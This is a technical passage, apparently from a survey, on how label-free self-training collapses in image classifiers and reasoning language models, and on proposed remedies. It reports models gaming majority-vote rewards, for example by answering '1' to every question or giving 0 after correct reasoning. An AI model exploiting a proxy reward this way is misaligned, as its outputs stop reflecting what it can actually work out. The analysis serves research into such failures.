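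Their explanation is that a change in the images can move most of one class across the fixed decision boundary and into another class's cluster. Similar images receive similar gradients, so entropy minimization tightens the merged cluster and pulls in the ambiguous images around it. This matches the logistic example, where the outcome depended on which side most examples started on.

Press and colleagues also found a way to estimate the original classifier's accuracy on new images without labels for those images. The more predictions change during adaptation, the less accurate the original classifier tends to be. The estimate was off by 5.75 percentage points on average across 23 datasets, and by 21.6 points on the worst one. Fitting it required labeled images with other kinds of corruption.

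### Collapse as of 2026

Researchers still treat collapse as an open problem. According to *COME* (2024), the usual remedies are to skip uncertain examples, keep the weights close to the original ones, or reset the model when it starts to collapse. *ZeroSiam* (2025) reports that a model can lower entropy without improving its answers by making all its scores larger or by shifting them toward one dominant class. It finds both problems especially severe with weaker starting models. *CAMA* (2026) proves that if every image in a batch gets the same prediction, the entropy objective is lowest only when that prediction puts all its probability on one class. The theorem doesn't show how often training reaches this worst case.

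Resets remain a strong baseline. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, triggers them when predictions drift instead of at fixed intervals, and reports accuracy 2 to 3 points higher than RDumb's on streams of a million images. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticizes RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and someone has to choose the interval. It also finds that performance declines over long runs on datasets without artificial corruptions, such as ImageNet-R and DomainNet. The decline affects even methods that take their targets from a slowly changing average of the model's past weights, which should in theory prevent it.

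### When self-training provably helps

Theorists have worked out conditions under which a model that trains on its own predictions, or on those of an earlier model, becomes more accurate. The main result comes from *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020). It treats inputs as neighbors if small alterations, such as shifting an image slightly, can connect them, and trains the new model to give neighbors the same answer. The argument has three main requirements:

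- Separation: neighbors almost always have the same true label.
- A good start: the pseudo-labels are right for most of each class.
- Expansion: any fairly small group of examples within a class has many neighbors outside the group. With an expansion factor of c, the group and its neighbors together are at least c times as large as the group.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 images in a class have wrong pseudo-labels and the expansion factor is 3. Together, the 200 images and their neighbors number at least 600, so at least 400 correctly labeled images are neighbors of mislabeled ones. A model that gives neighbors the same answer can't fit both sets of labels. Most of the labels are correct, so giving the right answer for all 1,000 images results in a lower loss than giving the wrong one.

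*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) proves a version of this result for cases where some errors matter more than others. The new model can beat the one that supplied its pseudo-labels if the expansion factor exceeds 3 and the pseudo-labels' error is below a set limit. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a similar result for linear classifiers, which can reach the right answer with fewer labels if they start close enough to it.

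The failures in the experiments violate different requirements. At the second hospital, the pseudo-labels for tumors were mostly wrong from the start, and the network's embeddings no longer separated the two classes. The expansion requirement fails when the mistakes form an isolated group. For example, if a language model gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of a question, the mistake has no correctly answered neighbors, so training for consistency between paraphrases will not correct it.

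Self-training can also do harm without any confidence term. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyzed linear regression with more features than examples. They fit a model to noisy labels, use it to label fresh inputs, fit a new model to those labels, and repeat. Each round removes some noise and some signal. In their simplest case, the error from lost signal after t rounds is

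r²s × [1 − (s / (s + τ))^(t + 1)]²

where r² is the power of the signal, s is the strength of the direction in the data that carries it, and τ is the number of features per example minus 1. For r² = 1, s = 25, τ = 1 and a noise variance of 4, their formulas give these total errors:

| Rounds of self-training | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.07 | 2.20 | 1.09 | 3.11 | 7.89 |

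The model does best after three rounds of self-training, and from the thirteenth round onward it does worse than with no self-training. Wu and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the best stopping point from the data, and prove that it is reliable in this linear setting. In the long run, the model loses the signal and its predictions shrink toward zero, which is the opposite of overconfidence.

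## When do language models trained on self-agreement become confidently wrong?

Like an image classifier, a language model can train on its own predictions, by treating its most frequent answer to each question as correct. In experiments on mathematics problems, this raised accuracy for a few hundred steps, sometimes as fast as training on correct answers did. With longer training on large sets of hard problems, most models then gave increasingly consistent answers to each problem while their accuracy fell. In extreme cases, they gave the same answer to every question.

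### How training on self-agreement works

For each problem, the model writes several solutions, usually 8 to 32, with enough randomness that they differ. Training with the majority-vote reward then makes solutions that end in the most common answer more probable.

The "majority" answer is the one with the most votes, which can be far fewer than half. If all the solutions agree, they earn equal rewards and the model learns nothing from that problem. Certainty rewards use the model's token probabilities instead of a vote.

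### How a small lead becomes certainty

He and colleagues worked out what one step of this training does. Let p be the probability that a solution ends in the most common answer. The objective is to raise the expected reward while paying β times the KL divergence from the current model. All solutions with the winning answer earn the same reward, so only their total probability has to change, and the objective for its new value p′ is

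p′ − β[p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))]

Setting the slope to zero gives

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β

Each step therefore adds 1/β to the log-odds of the winning answer. Solving for p′ gives He and colleagues' update:

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

At β = 1, an answer that starts at 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three steps. If that answer is wrong and the right one starts at 0.35, the right one falls to 0.04 over the same steps. These numbers assume that every step reaches the optimum of its objective, but real training moves only part of the way.

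He and colleagues proved that p approaches 1 under two assumptions. The most common answer must stay the same throughout, and each step must cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. The remaining gap, 1 − p, then eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. At β = 1 that factor is about 0.37 if every step reaches its optimum, and about 0.94 if each step covers a tenth of the distance. In the limit, the model gives only the answer that was most common at the start, and the solutions leading to it keep their original relative probabilities. The theorem in the main text assumes only that p rises at every step, which isn't enough because p could level off below 1. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger fixed-fraction assumption.

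Training on self-agreement can make an initially uncommon answer almost certain. The theorem was tested on four mathematics problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 solutions per step. The winning answers appeared in 7% to 15% of the solutions at the start and in 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps.

Assuming a stable winner is less safe with the eight solutions that He and colleagues normally used. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, the less probable answer wins 26% of eight-solution votes and ties in another 26%.

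The anchor in this derivation is also weaker than it looks because it penalizes distance from the model one step earlier, which slows training but doesn't limit how far it can go. An anchor to the original model would limit it. Starting from 0.40 at β = 1, the best value of p would be 0.64 at every step, so training would stop there. Keeping p at or below 0.9 would take a β of at least 0.38. He and colleagues used no anchor by default and tested one with a weight of 0.005. The comparison is rough because their algorithm also rescales the rewards, but an anchor this weak barely limits how close p can get to 1.

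They only sketch a proof that the same thing happens with the certainty rewards. The sketch doesn't cover self-certainty, which can be high for improbable solutions as well as probable ones.

### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiments, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on DAPO-17k, which contains about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. They also tested the model on problems from two American mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC. At first, training with the majority-vote reward matched or beat training on correct answers on all three tests. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell on both the training problems and the tests.

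They then varied four settings, one at a time, to see whether poor tuning was the cause. The table gives their results for the majority-vote reward.

| What they varied | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of sampling (temperature) | 0.6 or 0.8 | votes became unreliable early |
| | 1.2 | stable for longer, with a lower peak |
| Problems per weight update | 1 | collapse within 20 steps |
| | 64 | most stable |
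| Weight on an anchor | 0.005 | collapse about 40 steps later |
| Solutions per problem | 32 | collapse within 180 steps |
| | 16 | collapse within 220 steps |
| | 8 or fewer | no collapse in one pass through the data |

Updating on one problem at a time did badly because the model generated the solutions for all 64 updates before the first one, so the rewards were out of date. Sampling more solutions per problem hastened the collapse, which is more surprising because a larger vote better estimates the model's most likely answer. A likely reason is that small votes sometimes reward a different answer, which undoes some of the earlier sharpening.

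When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They conclude that the model's starting beliefs, rather than engineering choices, determine when collapse happens. But in their table of settings, the same model lasted fewer than 20 steps under one configuration and about 1,000 under another, which doesn't fit this conclusion well. The experiments support the narrower claim that tuning these settings postponed collapse on the full dataset but didn't prevent it.

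The study compared five rewards on the same model and data, tuning each separately. Training on the sequence-probability and entropy rewards failed by producing the short and repetitive answers described earlier. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined more gradually and did not collapse within one pass over the data. Self-certainty was the least sensitive to most settings, but it improved the model little.

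Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the opposite, with self-certainty leading to collapse in every combination of model and subject they tried. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra mathematical pre-training, collapse took about 200 steps on mathematics, while majority voting remained stable. The two studies used different models, problems and limits on response length, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. This evidence doesn't show that self-certainty is the safer reward.

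Accuracy also rises and then falls in larger models. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes on three sets of problems. On MATH and past AIME competitions, the model was as accurate on unseen problems as one trained with correct answers. Peak accuracy was about twice the original model's on all three sets. On the third set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then fell. On MATH, accuracy also fell once training went beyond two passes through the problems.

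Each step in that study used 16 problems, so the decline on DAPO began after the model had trained on between 6,400 and 9,600 of the dataset's 17,398 problems. Collapse can therefore happen without training on the same problems repeatedly.

### One answer for every question

After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, the 7B model ended its responses with 1 regardless of the question. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote the word "espionage" and answered 1 instead of 8. Before training, it had begun a sensible solution to the same question.

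A model that always answers 1 earns the highest possible reward, because the vote compares each solution only with the model's other solutions to the same problem, and these all agree. When accuracy fell, the training reward suddenly rose, and so did the KL divergence from the original model. The words before the answer became nearly random, so the model's token entropy was high even though its answers were completely predictable. A developer who watched only token entropy for signs of overconfidence would have missed the problem.

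Under the sharpening theorem, each problem keeps the answer that was most common at the start, so the theorem doesn't predict a switch to one fixed answer for every problem. Since 1 can't have been the most common answer to most of these problems at the start, the model's most common answer must have changed on most of them, which violates the theorem's first assumption. The theorem describes how a model becomes certain of its existing mistakes, whereas a model that switches to a fixed answer also loses the answers it had right.

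Rahman and colleagues describe a model that derived correct answers but reported wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using majority votes to determine the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams for a question about a sucrose solution, but gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about moment of inertia, it derived the correct expression and again answered 0. Every sampled solution to each question ended in 0, so they all received the full reward.

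In the science example, training spoiled the final answer more than the reasoning, which the vote doesn't count, while the DAPO model lost both. Two examples can't show which outcome is more typical, but the science example shows that a model's agreed answer can be a poor guide to what it can still work out.

### What happens on individual problems

He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each. Instead of votes, they used a certainty reward, which is the average log-probability of the tokens in a solution. They then checked the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always picking the most probable next token.

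In 22 of the 25 runs, training only made the model more certain of the greedy answer it started with, right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the two corrected runs, the highest-reward solution was usually right during training, so the reward favoured the right answer. In the run that went wrong, the highest-reward solution kept switching between right and wrong.

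In a follow-up experiment with a more hopeful result, He and colleagues picked six problems on which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong and trained a separate model on each. All six models grew more certain of a mistake on their own problem, but they also learned to solve two other problems that the original model got wrong. These were the same two problems on which answers had changed from wrong to right in the earlier runs. The reward already favoured the right answers to both, so they were about the easiest cases on which to see such a benefit.

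Part of the early gain may have little to do with reasoning. *No Free Lunch*, as cited by He et al., attributes it to models first learning to present their answers in the correct format. A model can learn this even from a problem it gets wrong. The paper attributes the later decline to training that suppresses the linking words that express uncertainty, which longer reasoning depends on.

### Where training on agreement has worked

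Another experiment by He and colleagues provides the best evidence that this training can do more than sharpen. They trained two mathematics models with majority votes on a small set of competition problems, then tested them on the same problems. The table compares the accuracy of a vote among 1,024 solutions before training with the accuracy of single solutions after training.

| Model | Vote before training | Single solution after training |
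|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

If training had only made each problem's winning answer certain, the last column would have matched the one before it. The winning answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on some problems. The theorem doesn't account for this because it treats each problem separately, while a real model can apply what it learns on one problem to another.

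Models trained on small sets were also much less likely to collapse. When He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across all three random seeds.

They then chose 32 problems on which the original model's vote was wrong and more than 40% of its solutions gave that wrong answer. During 100 steps of training on these problems, none of the model's votes were right, yet its accuracy on AIME and AMC problems rose. A model can therefore become certain of some wrong answers and still improve overall, at least when the mistakes are few.

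Some models withstand this training much longer than others. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, remained stable throughout the run by He and colleagues, and its reward matched the correct answers on more than 80% of solutions. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacked this preparation, that match rate fell almost to zero by step 200, and Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40.

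He and colleagues measure these differences by what they call the model collapse step, the step at which the vote-based reward matches the reward from correct answers on fewer than 1% of solutions. They trained seven models with settings that speed up collapse, and the collapse step ranged from 14 to 195. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers, and measuring the collapse step took about a fifth as many tokens as that training.

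The paper describes the measurement as needing no labels, but by the paper's own definition it needs them, because it compares the votes with correct answers. A developer without labels would have to detect collapse another way, such as by looking for a sudden jump in agreement. Seven models from three families is also a small sample for a general rule.

### Why some models gain and others don't

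In Rahman and colleagues' experiments with majority votes, only the models with extra mathematical pre-training improved. To look for an explanation, they trained models on just eight mathematics problems with correct labels. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct nearly reached its maximum reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. But Qwen improved by 29.7 points on MATH-500, a standard test, compared with 10.8 for Llama.

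They conclude that the Llama model was memorizing answers. Its solutions varied more than those of the Qwen models, so a lack of variety didn't explain the difference. But when another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the final answer, the Llama model did much worse, even on solutions with a correct answer. A vote on final answers can't show whether an answer follows from the reasoning.

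Researchers tested this explanation by varying how they prepared Llama-3.2-3B before training it with majority votes. Training it first on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning led to modest gains in the later training. Adding 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the solutions led to much larger gains. Training on the same problems with the reasoning removed did not help, with or without the extra text.

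This is good evidence that whether label-free training works can depend on the preparation. But the preparation used labels, because Rahman and colleagues kept only worked solutions whose final answers were correct. Labels had therefore already improved the model's beliefs before the voting began.

### When a wrong answer costs less than a right one

A model that always gives the same answer to a question earns a majority-vote reward of 1, whether that answer is right, wrong or unrelated to the question. Only the anchor, a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model, makes the total reward depend on which answer the model gives. If the original model gave an answer with probability a, a model that always gives it has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/a) from the original, so the anchor subtracts at least β ln(1/a) from the reward.

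The table applies this to one question. In this example, the original model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 25% of the time, and the answer "1" one time in a million. The last two columns show the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. For the unchanged model, the reward is how often its answers match the most common one.

| Outcome of training | KL divergence | Net reward at β = 0.001 | Net reward at β = 0.1 |
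|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.400 | 0.40 |
| Always the common wrong answer | 0.92 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| Always the right answer | 1.39 | 0.999 | 0.86 |
| Always "1" | 13.8 | 0.986 | −0.38 |

**A wrong initial majority.** The common wrong answer beats the right one at every β, and a stronger anchor widens the gap.

Wrong targets alone don't lead to collapse, though. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues used fixed labels and replaced some of them with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse at 50%. A model that answers 1 to every question gets very little reward under fixed labels but full reward under majority voting, because the votes change along with the model.

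The anchor is weak at β = 0.001, the weight used with the 7B model that ended up answering 1. At that weight, the penalty for the fixed answer is only 0.013 larger than for the common wrong answer. At β = 0.1, the fixed answer would score worse than no training at all. Even at the lower weight, a separate answer for each question scores slightly higher. A model probably ends up with the fixed answer anyway because one rule for all questions is easier to learn than thousands of separate answers, which is also why larger training sets carry more risk.

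A model can gain more reward by switching to a fixed answer on hard questions, where its solutions agree less often. If they already agree 95% of the time, it can gain at most 0.05, but if they agree only 30% of the time, it can gain up to 0.70. Consistent with this, the 7B model in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* collapsed sooner on DAPO than on the easier MATH problems. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse over three passes, though having fewer problems may also have helped.

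Models are more likely to become confidently wrong with long training, because all these pressures take time to have an effect. On large datasets, a run that was as good as training on labeled data after a few hundred steps could be useless after a thousand. The safe number of steps varies too much between models and settings to give a general rule.

### Which models the evidence covers

All of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen and Llama families. The largest, Qwen3-14B-Base, behaved much like the 7B model. It was stable on MATH, had mixed results on past AIME problems, and collapsed on DAPO.

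In both pairs of models that He and colleagues compared, the larger one collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed before the 1.7B version, and an 8B mathematics model based on Llama collapsed about 40 steps before its 3B counterpart. The researchers suggest that larger models fit noisy rewards faster. Two pairs of small models are a weak basis for predicting how leading commercial systems, which are much larger, would behave.

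The tasks were also narrow, nearly all of them mathematics, science or puzzle questions with a short final answer that a program can extract and compare. On open-ended questions, a program would first have to decide which answers count as the same. These experiments don't test how errors in that step would affect training.

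## Does rewarding varied answers across questions prevent collapse?

Majority voting gives the full reward to a model that repeats one answer for every question. Comparing answers across questions reveals the repetition, so a designer can add a reward for varying them. In a small network trained on its own majority votes, this reward stopped the model from giving the same answer to every question, but accuracy still fell to chance.

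### Confident answers in equal numbers

The idea is much older than language models. In 1991, Bridle, Heading and MacKay, in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, trained classifiers without labels by maximizing

H(average answer) − average H(answer)

where H is entropy. The InfoMax selection rule uses the same difference, which equals the mutual information between inputs and answers, a measure of how much an answer reveals about the input that produced it. *Discriminative Entropy Clustering* (2023) describes losses of this kind as common in unsupervised training.

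The table gives the score, in natural logarithms, for four ways of answering ten yes-or-no questions.

| Answers | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to every question | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| certain "yes" to every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| certain, five "yes" and five "no" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| certain, eight "yes" and two "no" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Hedging on every question and repeating one confident answer both score zero, so the objective rules out two trivial solutions. The maximum score is ln 2, or about 0.69, and any confident half-and-half split between yes and no reaches it, whether or not the answers are correct. Ten questions have 252 such splits. If five of the true answers are "yes", one split is entirely right, one is entirely wrong, and only 26 get at least eight questions right.

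Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 consistent sets of answers. Requiring half the answers to be yes narrows the choice about as much as two correct labels would. With 1,000 questions, the same requirement narrows it only about as much as five labels would.

Bridle and colleagues recognized that any confident, evenly sized division of the data is a global maximum of the objective, whether or not it follows natural classes. They trained a classifier with ten outputs on 30 points drawn from a single round cluster. The classifier divided the cluster into regions with roughly equal numbers of points and became more confident as training went on, although the data contained no natural classes.

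*Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* (Gomes, Krause and Perona, 2010) added a penalty on complicated boundaries between classes. On simple data with three clusters, a classifier that started with 50 categories ended up using three. On 1,400 photographs from four categories, the results matched the true categories best at the penalty strength that produced four clusters. The penalty helps if the true classes form clusters that a simple boundary can separate. In a language model, the boundary between what people commonly believe and what they don't could be as simple as the one between true and false.

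The objective does harm when the true answers aren't evenly split between "yes" and "no". If eight of ten true answers are "yes", the correct answers score 0.50, which is lower than the score for any even split. But an even split can get at most seven questions right, while always answering "yes" gets eight right.

Gomes and colleagues offer a way to adjust for this. The entropy of the average answer equals a constant minus the average answer's KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so a designer who knows the expected proportions can use them in place of the uniform distribution. Setting a minimum on the entropy of the average answer requires less knowledge. A designer who is sure only that each answer is right at least a fifth of the time could require 0.50, which rules out a single repeated answer without forcing an even split.

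### Why more questions can make collapse more likely

He et al. found that training was stable on small sets of problems but collapsed on large ones. Their single-problem theorem doesn't explain this. In the single-author preprint *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) attributes the difference to parameters that many problems share.

Ding's model has N yes-or-no problems. The log-odds of answering "yes" to problem i are

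zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ affects only that problem, v affects all of them, and λ sets how strongly. In a language model, v could be a general preference for a particular number or answer format. For each problem, the model samples three answers and reinforces the majority. If p is the probability of "yes", the average push on the log-odds is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below.

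Each update uses a small batch of problems, so any one problem gets only 1/N of the training. The shared parameter receives a signal from every batch. With step size η, the two effects add up to

rate of change of zᵢ = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

A larger training set slows the first part but not the second.

Suppose the credence in "yes" is 0.60 on half the problems and 0.40 on the other half. Their pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If sampling noise then moves v slightly and raises the credences to 0.62 and 0.42, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039, so on average they move v further toward "yes". If the credences had started at 0.90 and 0.10, the same change in log-odds would have produced an average push of about −0.003, back toward balance. A small shift grows when the two starting credences are between about 0.21 and 0.79, and shrinks when they are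 further apart.

A shared bias therefore grows while the problems are undecided and shrinks once they are decided. With more problems, each one takes longer to become decided, which gives the bias more time to grow. If it grows large enough to reverse the problems leaning the other way, they all end with the same answer. Ding estimates that this happens above a critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

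- δ is the size of the initial random nudge.
- λ is the strength of the shared parameter.
- a is the initial confidence, measured as the distance of the log-odds from zero, and F(a) is the push at that confidence.
- F* is the push at a credence of 0.79, about 0.096.

Halving λ roughly quadruples the critical number. Greater initial confidence also raises it. If every problem starts above 0.79 or below 0.21, the model predicts no collapse for any N.

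Ding tested this in simulations that started with balanced answers, 80% of them correct. With λ = 0.1 and initial credences of 0.62 and 0.38, the critical number was 536. Above it, the majority-vote reward approached 1 and accuracy fell to 50%, while below it accuracy stayed near 80%. As λ rose from 0.035 to 0.28, the critical number fell from 5,750 to 60. This agrees with the formula, in which a larger λ lowers the critical number both directly and by increasing the initial nudge δ. Making batches 16 times larger only about doubled the critical number. When all the problems started with confident answers, no answers changed, even in runs ten times longer.

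Ding's 536 is close to the 512 problems at which He and colleagues saw collapse, but this means little because Ding chose λ = 0.1 and did not measure it in a language model. The simulations also seem to disagree with the experiments about the effect of sampling more answers. Going from 3 samples to 16 raised Ding's critical number of problems from 548 to 1,557, which should make collapse less likely, but He and colleagues found that more samples made collapse come sooner. They measured training steps and not a critical number of problems, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but Ding's model may be missing something important about larger votes.

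### A bonus that stops the single answer but not the collapse

Ding's remedy is to add β times the entropy of the average answer in each batch. This is the variety part of the mutual-information objective, and majority voting already supplies the pressure toward confidence. The bonus has no effect while "yes" and "no" are balanced, and pushes back when a shared bias appears. The bias then grows at a rate proportional to

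(average of F′) − 4β × (average of p(1 − p))²

where F′ is the slope of F with respect to the log-odds. At p = 0.5, F′ is 1/8 and p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the expression equals 1/8 − β/4. It reaches zero at β = 1/2. This is the hardest case, so any weight above 1/2 damps the shared bias at every level of confidence.

In the simulations, no run collapsed when the reward for varied answers had a weight of 1/2 or more, even with 8,192 problems, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. A weight of 1/4 prevented collapse with 512 problems but not with 8,192. Designers can calculate the weight for this reward without labels, unlike the weights on the confidence terms in earlier sections.

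Ding then tried the bonus on a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained the network briefly with labels, which brought its accuracy to 82%, and then trained it on majority votes.

| Weight on the bonus | Runs ending mostly in one answer | Accuracy at the end |
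|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 8 | near 50% |
| 0.25 | 2 of 8 | near 50% |
| 0.5, 1 or 2 | 0 of 24 | near 50% |

With the larger weights, the network gave both answers about equally often, with a typical credence of about 0.999. But this was only one of many ways to split the questions evenly and confidently, and the answers no longer followed the sums. None of the simple digit features Ding checked matched the answers more than 58% of the time.

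This is because a real network has more than one shared direction. Some changes to its weights move many answers at once, some toward "yes" and others toward "no", without changing the overall balance between the two. Ding measured the strength of these shared directions before the label-free training. The one that moves every answer the same way had a strength of about 14,500, and the next three had strengths of 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300. By comparison, training on a problem affected its own answer with a strength of 94. Once the bonus suppresses the strongest direction, another can grow in its place. A complete remedy would have to suppress every strong direction unrelated to the network's current answers.

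In a second design, Ding forced the network to reverse its answer whenever the two halves of the input were swapped. None of 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 did after Ding added a strong shared bias back. This supports the claim that the shared direction causes the single-answer collapse. However, the design partly guarantees this stability, because a network that must reverse its answer for swapped inputs can't answer "yes" to all of them. Ding also counted a run as collapsed only if most of its answers were the same, so a network that followed an arbitrary balanced rule would have counted as stable.

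The theory also predicts collapse poorly in real networks. Ding used measurements of each network before label-free training to simulate whether it would collapse. The simulations ranked the risk well but matched the usual outcome in only 71% of cases, less than the 73% that always predicting collapse would have matched. One network with a predicted growth of almost zero collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the bonus remains unproven on the problem that motivated it.

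### Combining voting with self-certainty

Other remedies have at least been tested on language models. *Two is better than one*, from May 2026, combines two rewards, one for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same question and one for self-certainty. It scales each reward separately before averaging them, because otherwise self-certainty dominates. It also penalizes changes to the 2% of tokens that appear to contribute most to falling entropy.

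When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on agreement alone, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. With both rewards but no penalty, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. With the full method, accuracy did not collapse during any run. The table shows final GSM8K accuracy as a share of each run's peak.

| Model | Steps | Self-certainty alone | Both rewards and the penalty | Correct answers as reward |
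|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 0% | 89% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 340 | 0% | 95% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 200 | 81% | 98% | 99% |

These runs are too short to rule out a later collapse. With 126 problems per step, 340 steps cover about 43,000 problems, counting repeats. The most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed only after about four passes through 17,000 problems, or about 68,000 in total. Each result also comes from a single run.

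It isn't clear how much the penalty contributes. Strengths from 0.0005 to 0.1 all kept training stable for 280 steps, and 0.0005 is almost no penalty. The method also removes the usual limit on update size for the same tokens. This change, or chance, could explain part of the difference. In principle, a short fixed response ending in "1" would still score highly on both rewards, since it is predictable and always consistent.

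### Agreement across rephrased questions

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had another language model rewrite each training question. They then used the majority answer to each version as the pseudo-label for responses to the other. This makes it harder to earn a reward for an answer that depends on how the question is worded. But a model that answers "1" to everything would still earn the full reward, because it would answer "1" to both versions.

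Training was stable on MATH, a set of 7,500 problems, but collapsed on the larger DAPO-14k. The gains on MATH also came partly from having more questions. For Qwen3-8B-Base, majority voting on the original questions gave 89.8% on GSM8K. Adding the rewritten questions, each with its own vote, raised this to 93.5%, and exchanging the votes between versions only brought it to 93.7%. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, exchanging the votes helped more on one test, MATH500, where it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 50.2%.

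Zhang and colleagues had more success with a second version, in which a slowly changing average of the model's past weights supplies the pseudo-labels. Training stayed stable on both sets, with runs of about 300 steps on DAPO-14k. After training on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 91.9% on GSM8K, compared with 75.9% for rephrasing and 64.1% for ordinary majority voting. But the average changes so slowly that the original model still accounts for over a fifth of it after 300 steps. The experiment shows that nearly fixed labels delay collapse, but it would take a much longer run to show whether the average eventually drifts too.

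### Novelty among responses to one question

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, reward variety in the reasoning instead of the answers. Responses that agree with the majority get a reward between 0.5 and 1, and the others get one between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, a response gets a higher reward if its reasoning differs from that of the other responses. The method also includes an entropy bonus and allows larger increases in the probability of rare but highly rewarded responses.

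Across two models and three training sets, rewarding novelty beat majority voting by an average of 5.3 percentage points in single-response accuracy and 11.8 points in the chance that at least one of 16 responses was right. Among questions where the majority was wrong, the share with at least one correct response rose from 45.3% to 55.5% between steps 40 and 105 of training on 500 problems. Under majority voting, it fell from 45.1% to 38.3%.

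Varied answers matter because a later vote can correct a mistake only if the model still sometimes produces the right answer. But the novelty reward accounts for only part of the gain. When Zhou and colleagues trained on 30 competition problems, removing the novelty reward lowered single-response accuracy on a later competition from 17.1% to 15.9%, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 6.6%.

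These experiments mostly measure loss of variety, not collapse to one answer. The majority-vote models generally still did better than the untrained ones on single responses. A model that always answered "1" would also stay in the higher reward range, and it could earn the novelty reward by varying the text before that answer.

Zhou and colleagues also re-ran an earlier version of the rephrasing method. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and the same 500 training problems for every method. Each cell gives the accuracy of a single response, then the chance that at least one of 16 responses is right.

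| Method | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.4% / 89.6% | 10.0% / 32.4% | 5.5% / 30.0% |
| Majority voting | 79.3% / 83.2% | 10.0% / 28.0% | 7.2% / 29.9% |
| Rephrased questions | 77.6% / 89.2% | 13.6% / 25.9% | 10.5% / 30.3% |
| Novelty | 79.8% / 93.8% | 19.0% / 43.2% | 16.1% / 41.9% |

The re-run only partly confirms the advantage of rephrasing. When scored on single responses, rephrasing beat majority voting on both sets of AIME problems but not on MATH. Zhou and colleagues used the same settings for every method instead of tuning each one, which may have disadvantaged rephrasing. The results for novelty and for combined rewards come from the teams that developed those methods.

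## Can coherence be improved without a confidence term?

A designer can make credences coherent without a confidence term by changing them as little as possible. In the first section's example, the credences were 0.8 for A and 0.4 for not-A. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.7 and 0.3, which removes the violation completely, whereas hedging shrinks it by pulling both credences toward 0.5. The new pair is a projection, meaning the coherent point closest to the base credences. Because the method minimizes the change from the base credences, it doesn't favor answers near 0.5 or near certainty.

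### Why the nearest coherent credences are more accurate

The table gives the total squared error on A and not-A for four responses to the violation.

| Response | Credences in A and not-A | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
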